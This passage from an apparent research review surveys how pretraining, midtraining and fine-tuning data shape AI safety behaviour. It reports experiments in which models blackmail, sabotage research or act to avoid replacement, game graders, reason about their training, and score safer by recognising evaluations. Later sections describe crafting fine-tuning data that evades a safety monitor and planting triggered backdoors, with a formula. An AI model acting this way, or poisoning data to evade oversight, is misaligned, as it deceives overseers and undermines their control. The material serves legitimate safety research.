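The main experiment used models with 3 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens. Compared with filtering out the harmful documents, adding comments throughout pretraining produced models that followed the constitution more closely, resisted more jailbreaks, and less often chose the risky option in moral dilemmas that the training hadn't targeted. In a smaller version, Minder and colleagues trained a model to predict the comments but not the harmful documents around them. Its score for following the constitution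 fell almost to that of an ordinary model. A comment seems to help only if the model also learns the text that the comment is about.

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports a related effect without labels. As the share of toxic text in pretraining rose from 0 to 20 per cent, the uncorrected models wrote more toxic text. But correction, whether by prompting or by steering the model's internal activations, worked better on a model trained on 10 per cent toxic text than on one trained only on clean text. A likely reason is that a model represents toxicity more distinctly once it has seen enough of it, which makes the toxicity easier to correct. However, anyone who runs the weights without the correction gets the more toxic model.

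Labels can also apply to situations rather than texts. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) invented a token and trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens of documents about it. In these documents, AI systems misbehave for research purposes when the token is present and behave well otherwise. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on dangerous medical, financial and sports advice with the token in the system prompt, and tested it without the token. It gave risky advice 21 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for a model with the same fine-tuning and prompts but no training on the documents. On broader tests of misconduct, the rates were 17 and 41 per cent.

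This result did not hold reliably for models with 30 and 550 billion parameters. Prompts that resembled the training prompts also brought back some of the misconduct, even without the token. A much simpler method, inoculation prompting, instructs the model to give harmful advice during fine-tuning and drops the instruction afterwards. It needed no midtraining, and it suppressed risky advice better and broader misconduct about as well.

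### Stories about how AI behaves

Web text includes a lot about AI, from science fiction to research on how models might deceive their developers. A model playing an AI assistant may draw on these descriptions. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each.

One model, trained on ordinary text, was the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance* with a new midtraining stage. For the second, a blocklist removed most discussion of AI, which came to 9.3 per cent of the pretraining data. The other two trained on unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. These were written as papers, news articles, film plots and science fiction about an AI facing a high-stakes choice. The AI chose well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

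The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it follow the official specification or secretly preserve its own values. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from articles, podcasts and textbook chapters on AI safety. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the 2,671 questions based on articles, with almost 3,000 documents of each kind per question. None covered the 1,503 textbook questions. These are the shares of misaligned choices before any post-training:

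| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding 1 per cent of good examples did far more than removing 9 per cent of the text. Doing both gave about the same result as adding the examples alone. One reason may be that the AI in these examples often considers the bad option and explains why it rejects it. A model that has read almost nothing about AI has no such reasoning to draw on.

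The evidence that bad stories do harm is weaker. The model in the third row scored 51 per cent, where guessing would give 50, so it showed no preference either way, and the effect vanished on the textbook questions. Those questions are only a mild distribution shift, because they have the same format and author as the others. The filtered model's lower scores are better evidence that ordinary text about AI makes a model choose worse.

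Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same SFT and DPO. With a system prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest conduct, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action on 34 per cent of article questions, and the model with good examples on 9 per cent. The model with bad examples also chose it less often than the unfiltered model, a result similar to the finding about toxic text. Most of the safety examples in post-training concerned misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, and few addressed deception or the pursuit of power. Including more examples of the latter kind might have narrowed the gap between the models.

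Adding the good documents only at the end worked almost as well as including them throughout. Without the system prompt, the post-trained model chose badly 13.2 per cent of the time when the documents had appeared throughout, and 15.2 per cent when they had appeared only in a short extra stage after midtraining, which used less than a tenth as many synthetic tokens. The short stage is useful in practice because each full training run took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours.

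The good documents lowered the average score on seven ability tests from 49 per cent to between 45 and 47 per cent. They also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once and did not test the effect of reinforcement learning.

### The same documents in a reasoning model

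OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes a harder test of these documents. The researchers took a pretrained model about the size of the reasoning model o4-mini and trained one copy on 230,000 of the good documents, about 340 million tokens, and another on the same number of bad ones. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training so that it could not hide or amplify the effect.

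On the multiple-choice questions from *Alignment Pretraining*, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the original experiment. They were even smaller on the textbook questions.

The seven chat evaluations were less similar to the training documents. One used real ChatGPT conversations, selected because they tended to draw out deceptive answers, and another was a version of the blackmail scenario. The model trained on good documents and the model trained on bad ones scored about the same on five of the seven. The model trained on good documents did better on blackmail, while the one trained on bad documents did better on a benchmark of concern for human well-being. Both scored at least as well as the model that had skipped the stage.

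For agentic work, OpenAI tested whether a model secretly breaks rules or underperforms, and also used coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating. Models trained on the good documents scored best on some tests and worst on another, and the average scores did not differ significantly.

OpenAI suggests that training on text about misalignment of any kind may make the subject more salient to the model, so that it learns good conduct faster in later training. This would explain why bad documents sometimes helped as much as good ones. The explanation also fits the results on toxic text, but OpenAI did not test it. Scores on six of the seven chat evaluations improved during reinforcement learning whichever documents the model had trained on, and this improvement was larger than the effect of the documents.

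### Constitutional documents and ethical advice at Anthropic

Anthropic reported much larger effects two months later. Kutasov and colleagues believe that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what pretraining led it to expect of an AI, much of it from science fiction. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely to sabotage research when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

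To change these expectations, they trained base models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and on stories about AIs that behave that way. They then gave the models a small amount of ordinary chat training. With a large set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. The stories weren't written around blackmail or similar temptations, and many were about difficult but ordinary conversations.

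Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of the stories described the AI's inner life, showing it setting boundaries or staying calm under criticism. Kutasov and colleagues do not know whether these descriptions were necessary, or whether any story about a kind and ethical AI would have worked.

A set of conversations used in SFT improved conduct the most for the amount of data. The first attempts had imitated the test, using scenarios in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means. Selecting transcripts in which the AI simply behaved well had little effect. Transcripts in which it also explained its values reduced misconduct to about 3 per cent, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. With about 85 million tokens of such transcripts, the rate was about 1 per cent.

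A set of conversations totalling only 3 million tokens achieved the same result. In each, a user rather than the AI faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. The result depended on the quality of the answers. Claude drafted each one, then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without this rewriting, the misconduct rate was 19 per cent.

The model trained on the advice also generalised better, outperforming the models trained on imitations of the test in a broad automated audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such imitations, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Training on imitations of a test can therefore improve the test result while leaving much of the underlying problem in place.

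Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the effect of the constitutional documents would persist through reinforcement learning. They trained several versions of a smaller model on tasks that reward harmless behaviour. The versions that had trained on the documents showed less misconduct than the others at the start and throughout this training. These tasks should reduce misconduct anyway, so the experiment does not show whether the effect persists when a model trains mainly on mathematics and code.

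### How documents change what later examples teach

A set of examples usually fits more than one rule. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested whether documents can determine which rule a model learns. They wrote two specifications for a model that prefers cream cheese to Brie. One attributed such preferences to a liking for affordable things, the other to a liking for American things. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each specification, then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese.

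The first model went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second expressed more pro-American opinions. Both effects were weaker without fine-tuning on the cheese conversations, which taught each model to act on the reason given in its documents.

A more serious experiment used a specification about self-preservation that explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement. The researchers trained two Qwen models with 32 billion parameters on 41 million tokens of documents about the specification, then fine-tuned them on single-turn conversations that followed it. In the test, each model worked as a company's email agent, found out that it might be replaced, and had a chance to prevent this by causing harm. Misconduct fell from 68 to 5 per cent in Qwen 2.5 and from 54 to 7 per cent in Qwen 3. With fine-tuning on conversations that included written reasoning,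 but without the documents, misconduct was 48 per cent in Qwen 2.5 and 14 per cent in Qwen 3.

Here the training carried over from chat to agentic work, whereas Claude 4's safety training had not. It did not have to carry over to a new subject, because the specification already covered the motives that the test provokes. The documents' advantage also shrank with more fine-tuning. When Li and colleagues increased the number of conversations with written reasoning towards 80,000, Qwen 3's misconduct fell close to zero with or without the documents.

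Another experiment compared ways of writing a specification. Giving the reasons for five rules improved conduct, and so did adding detailed sub-rules of the same total length. With the rules alone, Qwen 2.5 twisted its own safety policies to justify harmful actions in 20 per cent of cases. Adding sub-rules reduced this to 12 per cent, and giving reasons reduced it to 2 per cent.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined how easily later training overrides such documents. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. It can follow a charter, which ranks crews by rules of fairness, or pick the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the charter and cost led to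 the same choice. When the two conflicted in the test, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time.

Replacing 164 of the assignments with ones that favoured the cheapest crew reduced this to 13 per cent. The other 98 per cent of the examples fitted both motives, so only these 164 showed which one the model should follow in fine-tuning. In the reverse experiment, a model trained to minimise cost similarly dropped from 92 to 46 per cent. In conversation, the two charter models endorsed the charter about equally often, so a chat test would have missed the change.

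Midtraining also helped only partly with rules that the fine-tuning never demonstrated. The researchers left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the fine-tuning examples. GLM followed these two 53 per cent of the time with the charter documents and 19 per cent without. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the figures were 37 and 26 per cent. In another setting, with documents about a fictional version of Python, models became less likely to follow the undemonstrated rules as fine-tuning went on.

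The experiments mostly used one training run per condition and an artificial task, and Baines and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have better training methods. But real post-training data probably contains some examples that reward the wrong motive. If 2 per cent is enough to reverse a preference, a developer can't rely on the documents to counteract them.

### Why the OpenAI and Anthropic results differ

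The two companies' experiments differed in almost every respect except the stage:

| | OpenAI | Kutasov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Accounts of AIs choosing well or badly | Documents about Claude's constitution, stories of well-behaved AIs |
| Amount | 340 million tokens | 14 million tokens of stories in one test, larger mixtures in others |
| Stage | After pretraining | After pretraining |
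| Later training | Mathematics, code and reasoning, no safety training | General chat, followed in some tests by training for harmlessness |
| Evaluation | Multiple choice, chat and agentic tasks | Blackmail and similar temptations, questions about the constitution, automated audits |

The amount of text is an unlikely explanation. OpenAI mentions that 340 million tokens may have been too few, but Kutasov and colleagues saw a significant effect from 14 million tokens of stories. They found less blackmail with larger sets of constitutional documents, but those sets also differed in content. Baines and colleagues varied the amount from 1 million to 1 billion tokens and found that the choice of fine-tuning examples made a larger difference than the amount of midtraining.

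Both companies added their documents after pretraining, so timing can't explain the difference between their results, but it might explain why OpenAI's effect faded. Direct tests of timing have given conflicting results. Tice and colleagues found that adding documents late worked almost as well as adding them early. Minder and colleagues found that comments added only during midtraining did not improve conduct in moral dilemmas. Including comments from the start improved the result by 19 percentage points, compared with about 4 points in a smaller model trained on less text. For jailbreaks, adding comments only during midtraining was enough.

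Minder and colleagues also trained their finished models further, on 60,000 examples about chemistry. All the models got worse at following the constitution and in the dilemmas, but those trained with comments from the start still did better than the others. Every model also became much easier to jailbreak, with success rates for one set of direct requests rising from about 2 per cent to between 20 and 60 per cent. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples prevented this. Neither group used reinforcement learning, so it is unknown whether an early start would have helped in OpenAI's experiment.

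The content of the documents is a more plausible cause. Anthropic's documents explain principles and often discuss Claude by name, whereas OpenAI's depict unrelated AIs in specific predicaments. Several experiments show that content matters, but their results don't consistently favor one kind. Li and colleagues improved conduct by adding reasons to rules. In Minder and colleagues' smaller models, first-person comments improved adherence to the constitution, but third-person comments hardly did. When Baines and colleagues replaced worked examples of two clauses with descriptions of the same length, the model followed those clauses less often. This suggests that some of what looks like learning from principles is learning from examples in the documents. None of these researchers trained the same model on both companies' documents.

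Differences in evaluation explain some of the disagreement. Anthropic's and OpenAI's results agree on blackmail, which is Anthropic's most striking figure and the chat evaluation on which OpenAI's good documents produced better results than its bad ones. But results on Anthropic's broader audits also improved, while OpenAI's agentic tests showed no overall benefit.

A model might also score well because it has learned what a test looks like. In *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer* (2026), models from three families scored safer on safety benchmarks when fine-tuned on about 106 million tokens of documents about the typical features of evaluations. Documents about AI safety research may have the same effect whether the AI in them behaves well or badly. This could be why both of OpenAI's midtrained models did at least as well as the third in chat, but OpenAI leaves the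 question to future work.

The training that comes afterwards has the most evidence behind it. In Li and colleagues' agentic tests, documents and fine-tuning together had a much larger effect than either alone, and OpenAI's models had no fine-tuning on aligned conduct. But Kutasov and colleagues reduced blackmail with only general chat training after the documents, so fine-tuning on aligned conduct isn't always necessary.

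Baines and colleagues compared SFT with reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous task, using a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model. The charter documents raised the rate of following the charter by 34 percentage points after SFT, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model could reason before answering, reinforcement learning weakened the effect only slightly, though the model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning and then chose the cheapest crew. These results support the idea that OpenAI's reinforcement learning eroded the documents' effect, but the task was far simpler. A direct test would train a model on Anthropic's documents, then mainly on mathematics and code.

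### The proposal to filter out text about training and evaluation

If knowledge of evaluations improves a model's scores, its developer might want to keep that knowledge out. In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, a LessWrong post of 26 November, Cam (2026) proposes that laboratories remove information about specific training environments, evaluations and methods of oversight from the pretraining data of potentially dangerous models.

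The aim is to make metagaming less useful. A model metagames when it reasons about how developers train or grade it instead of just doing the task. Cam cites reports that GLM-5.3 considered, unprompted, how its actions might affect its future behaviour through training, and that Mythos 5.2 reasoned in detail about how a reinforcement learning algorithm strengthens different behaviours. Filtering might also help developers keep catching alignment failures in the short term.

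An earlier LessWrong post, *the case for removing alignment and ml research*, went further and proposed removing documents about models' internal workings and about techniques for detecting misaligned AI. It predicted large gains in safety with almost no loss of general ability. The crudest version of this filtering would drop whole forums and the machine learning literature.

Cam's proposal is untested. Cam is confident that the filter would be somewhat useful, but describes the reasons as largely intuitive and conceptual. Cam wants more experiments before making formal recommendations, and Geodesic, the research group behind *Alignment Pretraining*, is now running some.

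Existing experiments provide only indirect evidence about whether removing text about evaluations from training data would make a capable model behave the same in tests and in use. Tice and colleagues filtered out discussion of AI in general, and they measured which action a model chose, not whether it reasoned about being tested. Some models scored safer after training on text about evaluations, so adding such knowledge can change results, but this doesn't show what removing it would do. An agent with web access could look up the missing information, as it could with biology filtered from its training data. Reinforcement learning also exposes a model to the training environments themselves, so it could learn about them even if its pretraining text never mentioned them.

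## Experiments that filter fine-tuning examples

SFT uses far less data than pretraining, so a developer can score every example, delete those that appear to teach an unwanted behavior, and train the model again. In experiments from 2026, this worked when the bad examples were a distinct group on one subject, but it mostly failed for the general habits of a chat assistant. Researchers have also built datasets that pass inspection but still make a model misbehave.

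### How to score a training example

The most reliable way to measure an example's effect is to retrain the model without it. Doing this for each of 25,000 examples would take 25,000 training runs, so researchers use estimates instead. Rosser, Lee and colleagues compared four kinds of estimate in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*.

Influence functions work with gradients. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises some quantity fastest. Let g(x) be the gradient for the log-probability of training example x, and g(b) the gradient for answers that show the unwanted behaviour. The example's score is

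g(b)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(x)

where H describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. A positive score means that training on x should make the behaviour more likely. H has far too many entries to compute for a model with billions of weights, so Rosser and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which took about two hours on eight H200 processors. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes a related test, which checks whether the gradients of insecure-code examples align with those of the harmful answers that the fine-tuned model goes on to give.

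Scoring examples with a probe takes less compute. A language model writes some answers that show the behaviour strongly and some that show the opposite. The researchers record the base model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads each answer. A simple classifier then finds the direction that best separates the two groups. A training example scores highly if its average activations lie far along that direction.

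The third method averages how SFT changed the activations over questions that bring out the behaviour, then checks whether the change on a given training example points in the same direction. In the last method, a judge model (a version of Gemini Flash) reads each example and rates it from −5 to 5 against a description of the behaviour. The judge is instructed to ignore the topic and look for patterns, such as deference or hedging, that could encourage the behaviour indirectly.

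### When the bad examples are known

Rosser and colleagues first tried the methods on a case with a known answer. They fine-tuned a model on a mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 ordinary conversations. This caused emergent misalignment, as narrow training on bad advice often does, and 18.7 per cent of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. For each method, the researchers then removed the 6,000 examples with the highest scores and retrained the model on the rest.

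| Method | Risky examples left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 6,000 | 18.7% |
| Random removal | 2,981 | 13.9% |
| Influence functions | 1,751 | 12.2% |
| Change in activations | 1,942 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| Judge model | 163 | 0% |
| Removal by known source | 0 | 0% |

Filtering with the judge worked as well as filtering with perfect knowledge of where each example came from. Influence functions used the most processor time and barely beat random removal. They also left fewer risky examples in the data than the activation method did, yet the resulting model was misaligned twice as often, so the number of bad examples a filter removes doesn't fully determine how misaligned the model will be.

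The task was easy in that half the dataset was bad and all the bad examples concerned the same subject. A judge can recognise that subject without knowing anything about how the model learns.

### Broad habits in Olmo 3

The main experiment concerned habits that no one had planted. Rosser and colleagues started from the midtrained version of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples, 1 per cent of the model's real SFT dataset. To save computation, they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of added ones. They then picked habits that the fine-tuned model showed more often than the midtrained one, including writing in bold type, presenting both sides of a question, leaning liberal, telling distressed users that their feelings are valid, and refusing requests.

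For each habit, they deleted the highest-scoring 10 per cent of examples, then the top 25 per cent, and retrained. With every scoring method, this generally did no better than deleting the same number at random, and often did worse. For the both-sides habit, they also removed examples in successive steps, using the judge's scores. The habit weakened as the dataset shrank, but random deletion weakened it just as fast.

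Most of the habits also appeared when the researchers fine-tuned the model on coding problems alone, or on science and reasoning problems alone. This suggests that no small set of examples is responsible for these habits, so deleting a quarter of the data still leaves enough to produce them.

Refusal was the exception, since deleting the highest-scoring examples reduced it and adding such examples to the coding data brought it back. The examples that teach refusal may be easier to isolate because refusals respond to particular requests.

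Rosser and colleagues stripped the asterisks that mark bold text from the training data, but the retrained model used bold in as many answers as before. Bold should have been the easiest habit to remove, since a program can find every instance. The result was disputed by a reader of the post, who understood that the original attempt covered only the coding data. In the reader's quick replication with Claude, removing bold from the right examples did help. The share of answers with bold reportedly rose from 29 to 96 per cent during fine-tuning, but the reader measured 69 per cent before any fine-tuning, possibly because the questions were different. If that figure is right, most of the model's use of bold predated fine-tuning.

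Rosser and colleagues raise the same doubt about the other habits they studied. Olmo 3's midtraining data included an earlier SFT dataset, and its developers adapted part of the later SFT dataset from it. To see what the midtrained model could already do, the researchers cut off the published SFT model's answers just before a habit appeared and had both models continue them. The midtrained model also showed most of the habits, and only refusal and the validation of feelings seemed to be new in the SFT model.

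That explains why filtering SFT data could not remove bold type, but not why it also failed to remove the validation of feelings, which the model apparently did learn from SFT.

The experiment's small scale is another reason for caution. On a test of whether a model acts like an assistant, the midtrained model scored above zero 14.5 per cent of the time, the researchers' fine-tuned copy 49 per cent, and the published model 98 per cent, so the copy had undergone only part of the change that full SFT produces. In a full run, with a hundred times the data and no adapter, the model might learn habits that depend more on particular examples.

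Evidence suggests that tracing can also work for preference training. Ai2, the institute that develops Olmo, reported in September 2026 that the company Goodfire had traced unwanted behaviour to individual examples in Olmo's preference training and tested targeted fixes. Each of those examples pairs a better answer with a worse one, which may make it easier to see what the example teaches.

### Changing the teacher in Gemini

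Filtering SFT data is only worthwhile if SFT has a large influence on the finished model. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, a post from June 2026, found that it does for Gemini. The researchers applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared them with the released models, which had also had reinforcement learning. The tests covered ethical dilemmas, refusals, a programming task that invited cheating, and 50,000 anonymised user prompts. The SFT-only and released versions behaved almost identically on nearly all of the tests.

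Reinforcement learning added little in this comparison, but one reader pointed out that the comparison can't separate the effect of SFT from that of pretraining. Another suggested that Google's safety training by reinforcement learning might be weak. Google DeepMind warns against applying the result to other model families, and at Anthropic reinforcement learning did reduce misconduct further.

A second post that month, Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, examined three traits of Gemini after SFT. When a user repeatedly told the model it was wrong, its answers expressed distress. When asked to summarise documents from 2026, it sometimes doubted that the year was 2026. It also resorted to blackmail in a version of the contrived scenario where Claude Opus 4 had done so.

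Besides deleting examples, the researchers changed the teacher, the model that writes the example answers. They fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on several sets of answers to 10,000 prompts from Olmo's SFT data. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 wrote one set, the original answers from that data. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 wrote the others.

The date confusion and the blackmail persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the teacher but largely disappeared with the other teachers. These runs all used the same prompts, so the prompts can't explain the difference, and neither can pretraining alone. Distress, however, fell when Olmo's prompts replaced Gemini's, regardless of which model wrote the answers, which suggests that something about the original prompts or Gemini's answers to them caused it.

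The researchers then looked for the answers that produced each trait. For blackmail, they selected the 540 prompts on which Gemini or the Olmo teachers had role-played, and for date confusion, the 734 on which either had mentioned a date. The trait appeared when Gemini answered only these prompts and the Olmo teachers answered the rest, and it went away when the two were swapped. But when the researchers dropped these prompts and kept Gemini's answers to all the others, the trait hardly changed.

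Dropping the role-play prompts leaves the model with no example of how to play a role, so it has to generalise from Gemini's other answers. Replacing the answers to those prompts gives it a different example to follow. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic gained much more from rewriting answers than from selecting them, which fits this explanation.

Blackmail was also harder to trace to a single source than date confusion. Almost every group of Gemini answers that the researchers added to the Olmo data increased blackmail, including a group of only 89 answers about refusals. A developer who replaced one source of the behaviour could easily leave several others.

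The Olmo teachers never blackmail, probably because they are too weak to notice the opportunity. But Gemini trained on Olmo's data noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than the other versions did, and it was the least likely to act on it.

### Why a trait survives the filter

The filter may miss mild examples. An answer that is slightly too deferential, or that plays a role slightly too eagerly, looks harmless by itself, but thousands of them could add up to a strong habit. Google DeepMind found that date confusion rose smoothly as Gemini's answers replaced a growing random share of Olmo's. The smooth rise is consistent with many answers each contributing a little, although the researchers consider other explanations equally possible. Missed mild examples can't explain the bold type in Olmo, if that result holds, because text without asterisks has no milder form of bold.

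Subliminal learning is a stranger possibility. Cloud and colleagues discovered it in 2025, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual experiment:

1. A system prompt tells a teacher model that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers, and a program discards every answer that contains anything other than numbers.
3. A student, which is a copy of the same model without the system prompt, trains on about 10,000 of these lists.
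4. Asked for its favourite animal, the student says "cat" far more often than before.

Readers could not find any reference to cats in the lists of numbers. The leading explanation is that the teacher model's preference for cats slightly changes which numbers it picks, and that a copy of the same model can most easily imitate those choices by acquiring the preference.

Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. It was strongest at an intermediate adapter size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. In one case they fine-tuned a Qwen model, with its default system prompt, on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The fine-tuned model mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers under the same system prompt but in only 13 per cent without it, close to the original 9 per cent. They did not find the effect in Llama 3.1.

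Google DeepMind doubts that subliminal learning explains the Gemini results. Subliminal learning normally requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash did not. The students also showed less date confusion than the teacher but more blackmail, so they weren't simply copying it. But a shared starting point may not be necessary when the data are ordinary text instead of numbers. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that a hidden preference passed between model families and survived 11 ways of cleaning the data, including a judge given the exact details of how the attack worked.

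Researchers disagree about what carried that preference. One view in the discussion of the Olmo study was that each text favoured the subject so slightly that only an expert would notice, which would make *Phantom Transfer* an extreme case of mild examples. A *Phantom Transfer* researcher suspected that the data strengthen a persona that happens to have the preference, through features spread too thinly over the text to filter out.

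A third possible explanation is that pretraining gives a model many characters it could play, and SFT mostly selects one. On this view, SFT moves the model toward the sort of assistant that would have written all the example answers, including that character's other habits. Deleting the examples of one habit changes little because the remaining examples still point to the same character.

The best direct evidence comes from studies of emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) compared a model's internal activity before and after harmful fine-tuning and found several features that correspond to misaligned personas. The strength of one, a toxic persona, predicted whether a model would misbehave. *Follow the Gradient* describes work by Soligo and colleagues in which different sets of bad examples led models to a similar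 internal representation of general misalignment. Olmo's habits also fit this account, since coding problems alone brought them out.

To test the idea further, Rosser and colleagues repeated some experiments on a version of Olmo 3 from before midtraining, which almost never acted like an assistant. It needed four times as much fine-tuning to become a coherent assistant, and then showed mostly the same habits. However, fine-tuning on a narrow subject now produced a model less like the one trained on the full dataset. This suggests that midtraining had supplied much of the character that SFT later selected. Filtering SFT data may therefore work better in models whose earlier training contained fewer assistant conversations, but few current models were trained that way.

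A single persona can't explain everything in Gemini. If the model had recognised itself as "Gemini" and taken on the whole character, the three traits should have appeared and disappeared together, but they did not.

### Data chosen to pass a filter

The traits in Olmo and Gemini arose by accident. Someone who wants a model to misbehave can choose data with the filter in mind.

In an Anthropic experiment described in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026), Claude tried to produce examples that would make a small research model misbehave without alerting a monitor much like the ones Anthropic uses in production. Claude could practise against the monitor, and given enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by placing the behaviour in fiction and role-play. Role-play also mattered most for blackmail in Gemini, where no one had been trying to hide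 anything.

The game deliberately favoured the attacker, who could practise on a copy of the monitor. An outside attacker would not normally have one, and screening is only one of Anthropic's defences. Still, the result suggests that a screen's success rate on ordinary data is little evidence of how well it catches examples that someone has searched for to get past it.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found a problem that arises however good the monitor is. They instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A copy of the model trained on these lists never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction. A copy trained on the combined set answered 72 per cent of questions from Michael in German, and none from anyone else.

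A hidden response to a particular cue is called a backdoor, and the cue is its trigger. People usually expect clean data to dilute a backdoor or leave it unchanged. Extra training does not explain the result, because training on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German.

The effect also appears outside subliminal learning. After a model was trained on 600 outdated bird names, again requested by Michael, at most a tenth of its answers to him sounded like the nineteenth century. Adding 20,000 modern bird names for other users to the training data raised this to 72 per cent. A small image classifier behaved similarly. In a test closer to safety, Clarke and colleagues used examples of a model gaming its grader, under a system prompt that asked for this. Training on these examples alone raised the share of misaligned answers under that prompt from 4.3 to 6.7 per cent.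 When clean examples under a normal prompt made up 80 per cent of the data, the share was 15.7 per cent, while answers under the normal prompt hardly changed. These are each run's highest rates during training, so they somewhat overstate the typical effect.

That system prompt was an inoculation prompt. It kept the misconduct from spreading to the normal prompt, but it also became a trigger.

The proposed explanation is about credit. In the poisoned examples, the task (continuing numbers) and the trigger (Michael) always occur together, so nothing in the data shows which of them goes with German. Training favours the explanation that needs the smaller change to the weights, which is the task, and the habit then stays dormant in conversations that have nothing to do with numbers. Clean examples contain the task without the German, which leaves Michael as the only explanation. Clarke and colleagues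 express this as a formula for the share of the trait that appears when the trigger does:

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q is how closely their tasks match, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to attribute the poisoned behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 3 per cent without clean data and 76 per cent with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. If the clean data is unrelated, q is 0 and L stays at 3 per cent.

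The formula is a simplified hypothesis and does not explain why Gemma 3 4B learned to answer in German from 50,000 or more poisoned lists with no clean data. The German habit also appeared when Clarke and colleagues trained all of Gemma's weights, unlike in Nief and colleagues' experiments, though it later faded in most runs. Clarke and colleagues used two small language models and data they constructed themselves, and did not test pretraining.

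### The limit on inspecting examples one by one

A filter that evaluates each example separately must treat the 5,000 German-derived lists the same way whatever else is in the dataset. Keeping them lets through the mixture that makes the model answer Michael in German, while removing them discards data that have no effect on their own and contain no German words. No such filter can be right both when the lists are used alone and when they are in the mixture, however capable the judge. The 100,000 clean lists offer no better grounds for removal, since they come from an ordinary model doing an ordinary task.

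Statistical sampling has the same limit. In the combined dataset, 4.8 per cent of the lists are poisoned, so a reviewer who reads 299 at random will see about 14 poisoned lists and find nothing wrong. The reviewer can then correctly state with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of the lists contain visible German, but this does not show what the model will learn.

A guarantee about a model's behaviour would have to concern the whole dataset and the model trained on it, and so far the only evidence comes from training the model and testing it. Tests can also miss the problem. A test without the name Michael would have found no German, and Draganov and colleagues report that audits of the finished model sometimes detected their attack but did worse when it was tied to a trigger. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising anything that identifies an example's source,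 such as a distinctive template, before mixing data from several models. In nine variants of the German experiment, removing the names from all the examples eliminated the effect. But the researchers knew what the trigger was, and they have not tested the approach on data where the developer does not know it.

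## What deployed systems show

A company usually trains a released model only once, so it can't compare the model with an otherwise identical one trained without the filter or the safety documents. But deployment provides evidence that experiments can't, because ordinary users send requests that no researcher thought of and attackers have real reasons to succeed. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey by Duan and colleagues from August 2026, covers five current practices: pretraining data filtering, post-training, monitoring, access control, and evaluations before release. Large developers combine several of these and publish far more about some than about others.

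### What developers disclose about their training data

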